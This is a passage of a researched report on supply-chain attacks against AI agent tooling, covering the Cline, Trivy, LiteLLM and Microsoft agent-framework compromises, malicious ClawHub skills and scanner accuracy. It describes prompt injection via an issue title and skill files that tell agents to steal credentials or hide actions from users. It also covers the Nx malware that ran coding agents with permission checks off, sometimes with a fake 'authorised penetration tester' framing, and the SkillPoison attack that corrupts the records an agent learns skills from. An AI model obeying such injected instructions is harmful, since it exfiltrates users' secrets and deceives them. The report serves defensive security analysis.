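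Someone used the remaining token on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline compared it with the previous release and found that the main program was byte-for-byte identical. The only changes were the version number and an added install hook, which installed the latest version of OpenClaw on the user's machine. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token. The editor extension was not affected.

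Snyk says the attacker exploited the flaw that Khan disclosed, but Khan writes "presumably", which fits the evidence better. The attacker certainly used a token that the nightly job could reach, and the failed jobs make it likely that they took it through the poisoned cache. It is a reasonable guess that they got in by writing an issue title, since anyone could get in that way and other researchers had already published the general technique.

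Cline called the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and found that nobody had accessed user data. The hook installed OpenClaw but did not connect it to a mailbox or any other account. But the researcher Yuval Zacharia, whom Snyk quotes, noted that an attacker who could send prompts to the installed agent would not need their own malware: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Security software might also overlook OpenClaw because it is a well-known developer tool.

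### The break-in at Trivy

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. Its compromise began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the attackers kept some access. One explanation, from Mondoo (2026), is that the team did not revoke everything at once, so an attacker with a valid token could have read the new secrets during the few days the work took. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) instead considers it highly likely that the attackers reused the original stolen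 token.

On 19 March the attackers used their access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which other projects use to run Trivy in their GitHub pipelines. Projects that referred to an old, trusted version by its tag then received the attackers' code without changing anything. The attackers copied the author names, dates and messages from the original commits onto the new ones to make them look old.

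The malicious code ran before the real scan, which then finished normally, so developers saw the results they expected. On GitHub's own machines, the code read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the jobs. On other machines, it searched more than 50 locations for SSH keys, cloud logins, registry tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If that failed and it had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there.

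Aqua Security contained the attack after about three hours. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a registry for ready-made software images. The malware contains a comment attributing it to TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua considers this plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but notes that the comment could be a false flag.

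### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaff, describe three weaknesses in the company's build pipeline.

All the pipeline's jobs shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner ran alongside the secrets used to publish releases. The developers had stored those secrets as environment variables, named values that any program in the job can read. They also had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline could fetch a newly published one. The company believes the compromised scanner read the variables during a routine scan and gave the attackers LiteLLM's PyPI credentials. Changing any one of these three choices might have prevented the theft.

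At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they bypassed the pipeline and that no malicious code entered the project's main branch on GitHub. A user who read all the source code there before installing would have found nothing wrong.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in version 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's proxy server and ran only if a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file. Python can run code from such files every time it starts, so a user only had to install the package. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, passwords in configuration files and cryptocurrency wallets.

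A bug in the attacker's code exposed the attack, as happened with XZ. The malware in 1.82.8 started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started another. The number of copies grew out of control, and the computer behaved oddly enough that someone looked into it.

The attackers may have had more than a PyPI token. After a user opened a public warning on GitHub, the owner's account closed it as "not planned" and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the malware to PyPI, inferred that the attackers had very likely taken full control of the LiteLLM author's accounts. LiteLLM also suspected that someone had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. If the attackers did control the owner's GitHub account, they could interfere with public warnings while users were still downloading the malware.

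### How many people downloaded it

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions, but FutureSearch found 46,996, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported "over 40 thousand".

Most of the gap between the download counts comes from how long each source thought the attack lasted. FutureSearch counted downloads for 46 minutes, up to 11:25 UTC, when it believed PyPI had blocked the packages. LiteLLM also put the period at about 40 minutes. By PyPI's timings, the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, and the block came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. PyPI runs the registry and blocked the packages itself, so its figure is the one to use. The two counts imply fairly similar download rates, at about 1,000 a minute for FutureSearch's and about 780 a minute for PyPI's.

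Neither figure is a count of victims. A build server may download the same package many times a day, and some downloads only copy the registry to a mirror. About 14,500 of the downloads in FutureSearch's count were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only on machines that loaded the proxy server.

People could also get LiteLLM without choosing it. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol, might have installed it as a dependency. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. One add-on, *pydantic-ai-litellm*, connects the agent framework Pydantic AI to LiteLLM and had about 21,300 downloads in a month, according to PyPI Stats. It is a separate package, so Pydantic AI users do not necessarily have LiteLLM. OpenClaw's core comes from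 npm, and installing it from there would not bring in a Python library from PyPI.

### The poisoned releases of Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents in Python. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions on PyPI, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that both were gone by about 21:30.

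The second upload is worrying because it shows that the attacker could still publish after the first bad release was removed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays an account from OX Security, whose researchers were still studying the malicious 1.26.1 when the package went back to the clean 1.26.0. The attacker then uploaded 1.26.2 with the same malware in differently named files.

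Both versions used a `.pth` file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had, so the malware ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed, even if no program loaded agent-framework. It could run during a test or when an editor started Python in the background. The attacker left the framework's genuine core in place, and applications kept working. Uninstalling the package the normal way could run the malware once more, because the uninstaller is a Python program.

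The malware collected environment variables whose names suggested passwords or keys, and looked for more in up to 300 other running programs. It also copied up to 60 credential files, including npm settings, Hugging Face tokens and logins for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Where it ran on Azure, it could also request new credentials. Azure can give a program its own identity so that developers do not have to store a password for it, and any code running in the same place can use that identity. Version 1.26.2 added a similar request for GitHub Actions workflows.

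The security company JFrog found that the request aimed at Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed and would have failed, according to KBY Technologies. But the pipeline's existing access token could still have leaked if developers had put it in an environment variable.

The attacker chose a poor place to send the data. The malware sent it to webhook.site, a free public service that developers use to test web requests, and did not retry if delivery failed. Read confirmed that the attacker was on the free tier and had captured at most 50 requests. Because the malware ran at every Python start, one machine could have sent several requests, so there may have been fewer than 50 victims. At its usual rate of about 41,000 a week, the package would have had only about 200 downloads while the malicious versions were available. Each captured request could still contain a full set of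 working credentials for a company's cloud and build systems.

As of 22 November, Microsoft had not said how the attacker was able to publish. The project's GitHub repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malware. A normal release includes a source archive and a matching version of the framework's core, but 1.26.1 had neither. Read takes this as a sign that someone may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly, which would fit a stolen token or account.

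Microsoft told The Register only that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. The Register suggested that the attacker had got into an administrator's GitHub account, but nobody else has confirmed that. Earlier in 2026, an attacker stole the PyPI token for durabletask, another Microsoft Python package, and published a malicious version. Wiz has not found a link between the two incidents.

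### How one stolen credential opens the next package

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that the attacker hopes someone will install. The LiteLLM attackers instead put malware into a package that people already used. PyPI explains how this kind of attack can spread from one package to another. A developer installs the malicious version on a computer that also holds the publishing token for a different package. The malware copies the token, and the attacker uses it to publish a malicious version of that package. Some of its users also have publishing tokens, so the process can repeat.

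Trivy was an especially good starting point for the attackers because projects run it in the same pipelines that build and publish their software. PyPI also traces the malicious releases of telnyx, a Python package for a phone and messaging service, to the Trivy compromise. Aqua Security warned that the attackers were also using stolen npm tokens to spread malware through that registry.

An attacker who spreads by stealing publishing tokens needs each malicious release to yield, on average, at least one more usable token before someone removes it. A package with few users may be enough if those users are developers. Agent frameworks are attractive to this kind of attacker, regardless of any email or browser access they have, because many of the people who install them also publish software.

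Owners can shut attackers out by replacing every stolen credential, but the cases of 2026 show how easily they miss one. Cline deleted the wrong token and then checked an incomplete list. The Trivy team's first attempt to replace its credentials left the attackers with access for almost three weeks. In June 2026 more than 70 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories went offline after attackers put malware into them. Microsoft confirmed that it had taken them down to investigate, Techzine reported. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the breach to stolen credentials that someone had forgotten to change.

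Cline now tests the old credential to make sure it no longer works. It has also switched its npm releases to trusted publishing, which comes with the provenance attestation that version 2.3.0 lacked. LiteLLM and Telnyx have adopted trusted publishing too. Trusted publishing uses credentials that expire quickly, so the owner can't forget to revoke an old token.

Short-lived publishing credentials would have stopped the Cline release of 17 February, which depended on a token that was still valid eight days after the owners thought they had cancelled it. They would not necessarily have stopped an attack during the nightly job, because hostile code in a job that has the right to publish can request a credential just as the real release script does. But the attacker would have had to publish that same night, and the release would have appeared in the logs of Cline's own pipeline.

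### What an agent in the pipeline changes

Nearly everything in the Cline attack was familiar to security researchers, including the cache technique and the theft of release secrets, which both predate AI agents. The agent changed who could start the attack. An outsider who wanted to run code in a project's pipeline would usually have to get a change accepted, take over a maintainer's account or find a badly configured job. At Cline, an outsider could do it by opening an issue and writing a sentence in it. Cline concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text is equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

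Ordinary automated jobs have a related weakness. If a job pastes the title of a pull request into a shell command, an attacker can put a command of their own in the title. The standard fix, which PyPI recommends, is to pass such text in an environment variable so that the shell treats it as data. Snyk similarly advises against inserting issue titles directly into an AI agent's prompt, and compares the mistake to SQL injection, where a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command.

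A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model reads both as text. An agent that sorts issues has to read them, and it would see the same words even if it fetched the title with a tool. Filtering the input may catch some attacks, but it is safer to assume that a stranger will sometimes control what the agent does. Khan therefore recommended limiting Cline's agent to reading files and running a few GitHub commands, and preventing any job with publishing secrets from using the cache. Cline instead removed the agent and says any replacement will be read-only and have no shell.

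This evidence does not show that agents are the main way into build pipelines. The published accounts of the Trivy and LiteLLM break-ins do not involve an agent, the Microsoft break-in is unexplained, and the attacker's first step at Cline remains unproven. Agents can also help an attacker after the break-in. Snyk reports that in August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a set of build tools on npm, started AI coding agents already on developers' machines, turned off their permission checks, and used them to find and send out secrets.

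OpenClaw's AI reviewers also read text from strangers every day. Trusted publishing protects the core from the kind of token theft that hit LiteLLM. However, the person who approves a release approves the source code, and would not see hostile files that a poisoned cache added during the build. The risk depends largely on whether the reviewing agents can run commands and whether their jobs share a cache with the job that publishes releases.

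## Malicious packages and skills in public registries

Almost anyone can publish on npm, PyPI or ClawHub. In registry poisoning, an attacker uploads a malicious package or skill under their own account and waits for people to install it. They don't need to earn a maintainer's trust or steal a publishing token, and they can upload hundreds of items in a day. But a new upload has no users, so the attacker has to give people, or their agents, a reason to install it.

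### Getting people to install a stranger's package

Many attackers imitate names that people already trust. In July 2017 an npm user called hacktask published about 40 packages with names very close to popular ones. A developer who wanted `cross-env` but typed `crossenv` got a package that sent their environment variables, which often include passwords and tokens, to the attacker. In early 2026 the security company Koi (2026) found more than two dozen malicious skills on ClawHub that used variants of the registry's name, such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`.

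Dependency confusion exploits the way some build tools choose between registries, so unlike a lookalike name, it does not rely on someone making a mistake such as a typing error. Many companies keep packages written for their own use in a private registry. Some build tools check both that registry and a public one, and fetch whichever package has the highest version number. If an attacker learns the name of an internal package and publishes one with the same name and a higher version number, such as 99.0.0, in the public registry, these tools will fetch the attacker's package. The researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this in February 2021. He collected internal names that companies had accidentally exposed, uploaded harmless packages under those names, and got his code to run inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal.

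Attackers can also exploit mistakes by language models that write code. These models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and if a model invents the same name often enough, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install the package. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed several models recommending `huggingface-cli`, which was the name of a real command but not of any package on PyPI. He uploaded an empty package under that name and reported in 2024 that it had over 30,000 downloads in three months.

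Package names invented by a model are more dangerous when an agent can run the install command itself, because no developer is there to notice an unfamiliar package. The agent could check that the package exists before installing it, but that only helps until an attacker registers the name.

### How a page of instructions can be an attack

A malicious skill can work without any code, whereas a malicious npm package must contain code that does the harm or downloads other code that does. When the user's request matches the skill's description, the agent reads the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, so an attacker can include a sentence there telling the agent which files to read and where to send them.

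*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 malicious skills and found 632 flaws, such as commands that steal passwords or instructions to hide something from the user. Of these flaws, 84.2% were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% were in scripts. A reviewer who checked only the code, as for an npm package, would have missed most of them.

Some instructions in malicious skills target the model and may direct it to ignore its safety rules or to carry out an extra step without disclosing it. One skill, named `email`, secretly blind-copied the attacker on every message. Such a skill uses access the user has already given the agent, so security software may have no break-in to detect.

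Other skills target the user. The author claims in the documentation that the skill won't work until the user installs a helper program, which is malware. The skill serves mainly to persuade the user to follow these setup steps.

An attacker usually has to make a malicious package or skill look harmless. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) lists 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid a payload behind a harmless-looking purpose. Most of these 82 stole credentials or installed malware. Others recorded the user's conversations or connected the agent to a server that let the attacker send it commands.

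### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, nearly one in eight. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. 335 of the malicious skills appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi made public on 1 February and named ClawHavoc.

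The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools and 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. It also found 57 YouTube utilities, which might appeal to anyone, and 17 skills that were presented as connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive.

The malicious skills' documentation looked professional. Antiy CERT describes files of 500 to 700 lines, which it thinks the attackers probably wrote with AI. Under the heading "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill needed a program called openclaw-agent. They told Windows users to download an archive from GitHub and run the program inside, and Mac users to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal.

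On a Mac, the command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT points out that many OpenClaw users are engineers who would be wary of a program attached to an email. But people who set up AI tools are used to installing extra components, so one more didn't seem strange.

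Researchers disagree about whom the fake prerequisites were meant to fool. Antiy CERT treats them as a trick on people. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same text as an instruction that the agent obeys by downloading and running the program itself. The wording Koi published addresses a person, but it could still have worked on an agent. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking, so a user who told the agent to set up the skill might never have seen the command.

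Most of ClawHavoc made little use of its victims' AI agents. The malware would have stolen the same passwords from people who didn't use OpenClaw, and the attackers used ClawHub mainly to distribute it. One of the six skills outside the main campaign, `rankaj`, targeted OpenClaw itself. It posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's settings file, which can hold keys for paid AI services, to webhook.site, a free service that the attacker on Microsoft's agent-framework also used nine months later. Two others were Polymarket search tools with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of lines of normal-looking code. The backdoor opened when the user ran a search.

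Later counts were higher. Antiy CERT reported 1,184 malicious packages on 5 February, counting every one in ClawHub's history, including those the registry had removed. Two accounts had uploaded 90% of the 1,184. Koi had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February, when the registry held over 10,700 skills. The three totals therefore do not show steady growth.

Nobody has established how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy CERT found 60 of the packages still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. Some of those downloads may have come from automated tools or researchers. Anyone who installed a skill but skipped its fake prerequisite would also have avoided the malware.

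### ClawHub's first defences and what got past them

ClawHub responded within days. Peter Steinberger added a button for reporting skills, and the registry now hides any skill that three different users report.

Later in February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarise what a skill's instructions and scripts do. ClawHub approves a skill if the result is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks downloads if it is malicious. It rescans skills daily in case the verdict changes. OpenClaw told users that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language has no virus signature. The project also built its own reviewer, ClawScan, which began as a Codex agent prompted to look for risks specific to AI agents.

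Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May 2026, while these checks were running, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of them claimed to help users of TradingView, a site for market charts. They had almost the same fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, but the attackers had changed the server and the malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and had no verdict on the other, even though by then the pattern had been public for more than three months and had appeared in over 300 skills.

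A third skill, `omnicogg`, delivered Atomic macOS Stealer from a server that researchers had already linked to the earlier attacks. The security company JFrog had exposed the skill in March, but in mid-May people could still download it and VirusTotal rated it clean. The attacker had packaged the skill in a way that kept scanners from examining the harmful part.

The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One, `money-radar`, offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website and recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time. A user who asked for neutral advice would get the products that paid the publisher best. Because the publisher wrote the skill for this purpose, it counts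 as a supply-chain compromise even though the installed file never changed.

The other, `letssendit`, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and could then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 considers this fraud. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

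In June 2026 ClawHub tightened its checks with help from the chip company NVIDIA. Each new version of a skill now goes through three scans before publication: a search for dangerous code patterns, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for problems such as hidden instructions or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. ClawScan uses all three results and the publisher's history to rate the version clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector warnings alone do not block a skill. According to OpenClaw, every skill also comes with a Skill Card describing what it can do and where it came from, based on ClawHub's own checks rather than the publisher's description.

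### Why estimates of malicious skills differ so much

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from about one in 600 to more than one in four. The most useful comparison is between two studies with Yi Liu as lead author, which drew on the same two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, a month apart. Both marketplaces mostly index skills from public GitHub repositories.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, using fixed rules and language models, and found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of them. The paper's definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, because its method could not reliably tell these apart. A skill that doesn't pin the version of a dependency would count, as would many legitimate security-testing tools. Security-testing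 skills had the highest rate, at 67.4%.

The same study found that 5.2% of skills contained high-severity patterns, which it describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent. But it assigned a severity to each pattern in advance, so a skill with disguised code, for example, was rated high-severity whatever its author intended.

Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and flagged 4,287 as suspicious in a first scan. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it tried to steal them or contact unexpected servers. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers separately reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The marketplaces removed all 157.

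The count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound. The researchers ran each skill for at most 60 seconds at a time, and some attacks start later than that or need several sessions. When they checked a sample of the unconfirmed suspicious skills, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. If many of those triggers were hostile, the true number would be far higher.

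Even so, most of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The 26.1% figure is the share of skills containing something a cautious reviewer might question, not the share that are malicious. Researchers caught far fewer than 1% of skills doing harm.

The results of ClawHub studies depend heavily on the date. *ClawdPwned*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of risks in language model applications and judged 49 likely to be malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) released ClawScan's verdicts on 67,453 skills, including 206 rated malicious.

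| Study | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on two marketplaces, December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns, including careless code | 26.1% (5.2% high-severity) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on the same marketplaces, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox that two researchers confirmed | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills that a researcher checked | 341 (11.9%) |
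| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub, early 2026 | "Likely malicious" against a standard risk list | 49 (1.9%) |
| Koc and Paz | 67,453 on ClawHub, mid-2026 | ClawScan verdict of malicious | 206 (0.3%) |

Koi and *ClawdPwned* examined the same registry when it was about the same size, but Koi found seven times as many malicious skills. The examples in *ClawdPwned* include skills from two accounts that Antiy CERT also lists, but none from hightower6eu, which uploaded more than half of Antiy CERT's total. *ClawdPwned* may have missed most of that account's skills by sampling the registry just before the mass upload of 31 January or just after ClawHub's clean-up. It could also have used a stricter standard for calling a skill malicious.

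Mass uploads distort the other figures too. One attacker was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counted copies of the same skill separately if they had different names or authors. An attacker who uploads a hundred copies of one skill greatly raises the rate of malicious skills, but may not reach many more victims.

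The share of malicious skills in a registry is a poor guide to a user's risk of installing a malicious one, because downloads are concentrated on a small number of skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top tenth of ClawHub skills accounted for 46.93% of downloads in June 2026. Someone who installs only well-known skills faces a different risk from someone who searches for a free crypto bot and takes the first result.

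Users can't rely much on each other's reviews, because 77.86% of the skills listed in June 2026 had no stars and no comments. The registry had grown from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. Avoiding skills that ask for powerful access doesn't help much either. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one sensitive capability in 85.06% of the skills they could read, and of shell commands in 58.08%. Most of these skills are presumably not malicious, since an agent needs such access to do useful work.

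### How well scanners find malicious skills

A scanner has to distinguish honest skills from malicious ones that may look almost identical. An honest weather skill reads its API key from a file and sends it to the weather service, while a malicious skill reads a key the same way but sends it to an attacker. The maintainers of a library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found that scanners regularly raised false alarms about skills that only used their own keys.

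OpenClaw compared ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of them, VirusTotal 7.75% and the search for dangerous code 6.57%. Only 0.69% were flagged by all three, though OpenClaw had expected the scanners to agree on most skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, another registry, and found only 33 that all five classified as malicious.

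OpenClaw argues that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, and that ClawScan is needed to weigh their results. This is plausible. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, and SkillSpector only 14, which suggests that most of the 206 contained recognisable malware. However, ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it rates a skill, so its ratings may be based on VirusTotal's results. Their agreement therefore can't show that VirusTotal was right.

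Xiong and Zhang tested the scanners against human judgement. Two people with experience in the field labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used these labels to estimate each scanner's recall, the share of problem skills it catches. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61.06%, VirusTotal 25.11% and the code search 21.67%. The reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

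These results are worse than they would be for malware alone, because the reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, including risks to privacy or money, and a virus scanner isn't designed to find most of those. The sample was also narrow, since it came from a pool of 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. It left out newer skills and any that had changed since.

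Guo and colleagues built a much larger test, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated most of the rest. Before accepting a generated skill, they had a real coding agent load it in a sandbox and checked that the harmful behaviour occurred. It occurred in 94.5% of the attacks that relied on code and 75.8% of those that relied on instructions to the model. The models' own safeguards may have stopped some attacks, but they did not stop most of them.

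Of the 12 detection tools tested on this collection, the best one designed for skills had an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 combines precision, the share of a tool's warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious skills it catches. The tools did noticeably worse on attacks that worked through instructions. Scanners for ordinary packages and filters for prompt injection each covered only half of the problem. One tool flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

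The benchmark also shows that tests on real attacks can be misleading. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66.3 percentage points depending on which malicious skills the researchers used. It was the best tool on skills collected from public sources, but near the bottom on the full set. The public samples were unusually easy for it because 86.3% of them used a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc, and two accounts had produced 81% of them. A registry that judged its scanner by how well it would have caught ClawHavoc could therefore overestimate how well it would detect other attacks.

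Malicious skills are also rare, so even a good scanner can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a scanner caught 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless ones. If 206 of ClawHub's 67,453 skills were malicious, it would catch about 185 of them but also flag about 3,360 harmless skills. Roughly 19 out of 20 warnings would be wrong. ClawHub therefore has good reason to attach warnings to suspicious skills rather than block them all, but users will probably learn to ignore the warnings if so many are false.

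Human review can remove many of the false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Its developers read all 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of those 400, 262 came from three registries that already had security checks. Scanning has made crude attacks harder and gives reviewers a list to start from, but some malicious skills still get past both the scanners and the models that read them.

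### When an agent writes its own skill

Some agents can write their own skills by going through records of completed tasks, picking out what worked and saving it as a skill for next time. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make this process produce a harmful skill without publishing anything or editing a file.

The attack uses a behaviour that is right in some situations and wrong in others. For example, an agent clearing out a test folder might sensibly delete old files without asking, but doing so in a folder of family photos would be disastrous. The attacker selects records of successful tasks in which the behaviour helped, then adds notes crediting the behaviour for the success. The records cover several kinds of task, so the behaviour looks useful everywhere. The agent then writes the behaviour into a skill without the conditions that made it safe.

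Every record is genuine, and every task in the records succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 95.71% on three benchmarks. They also tested two older attacks, which put openly hostile behaviour into the records. Those attacks fully succeeded in only 3 of 36 attempts, and the systems that write the skills rejected 24 outright.

The attacker needs a good deal of access, because they must be able to choose some of the records the agent learns from and attach notes to them. On a personal OpenClaw installation, these records would normally be on the user's computer, and someone who could tamper with them there could probably edit the skills directly. The attack is more realistic if many agents learn from a shared collection of records that outsiders can contribute to.

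Whether this is a supply-chain compromise depends on where the records come from. If the agent learns only from its own work on the user's computer, the user has installed nothing from the attacker, and the harm is closer to persistent prompt injection. If the agent downloads records from a shared collection, that collection is much like a registry, and the attacker's selection and notes are part of what the user installed. The case also changes if the user publishes the finished skill on ClawHub, because everyone who installs it then receives a harmful file from an honest publisher.

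OpenClaw's Skill Workshop turns an agent's work into proposed skills. Zhang and colleagues did not test it. Users can review and revise each proposal before it takes effect, which would give them a chance to stop a bad one, but they would have to notice that a condition was missing from advice that had worked every time so far. A malware scanner would be little help, because the skill would contain no malware.

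## What email, browser and credential access adds to a compromise

The harm that hostile code can do inside an agent framework depends on what the user has connected to it. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) calls OpenClaw "an unbounded attack surface with access to your credentials", which suggests that a compromised agent is worse than other compromised software.

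An ordinary package can already do most of what people fear from an agent. A package from npm normally runs as the user who installed it, so it can read that user's files, start programs and connect to the internet. The OpenClaw project warns that any process with disk access can read the agent's saved conversations. A hostile compression library could therefore copy the tokens in `~/.openclaw` about as easily as a hostile version of OpenClaw could.

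On a Mac, Apple's privacy system, TCC, offers a little protection by asking for the user's consent before a program opens certain folders, including Desktop, Documents and Downloads. However, The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that TCC applies the settings of the app responsible for a process. A command run in Terminal gets whatever access the user has given Terminal, so someone who once let Terminal open Documents has also given that access to every package they run there. The article's list of protected folders does not include hidden ones such as `~/.openclaw` or `~/.ssh`.

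Attackers have mostly treated agent frameworks like any other software package. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework collected environment variables and credential files, which it could have done from any other Python package. In the 2025 Nx attack, the attacker tried both ordinary code and AI tools on the same machines, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

### What the Nx attack took

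On 26 August 2025 an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of several packages from Nx, a set of build tools with millions of installs a week. According to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, the packages' install hook ran on Macs and Linux machines, where it read environment variables, copied npm tokens and got the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line program. The malware also looked for three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with permission checks turned off and prompted them to list files that might hold wallets, keys or passwords. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

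The ordinary search found far more secrets than the AI tools did. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and that Wiz or others verified more than 2,000 of those secrets. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. The AI tools contributed over 20,000 files to Wiz's sample, but these contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

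The AI search could fail at several points. Wiz found an AI tool on about half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on a third. Of the 366 systems where GitGuardian saw the malware target these tools, only 95 produced the list of files. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker changed the prompt twice during the attack. One version described the model as an authorised penetration tester, which led to more refusals.

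Two days later, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which also did not require an AI agent. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767, and both found more working credentials inside.

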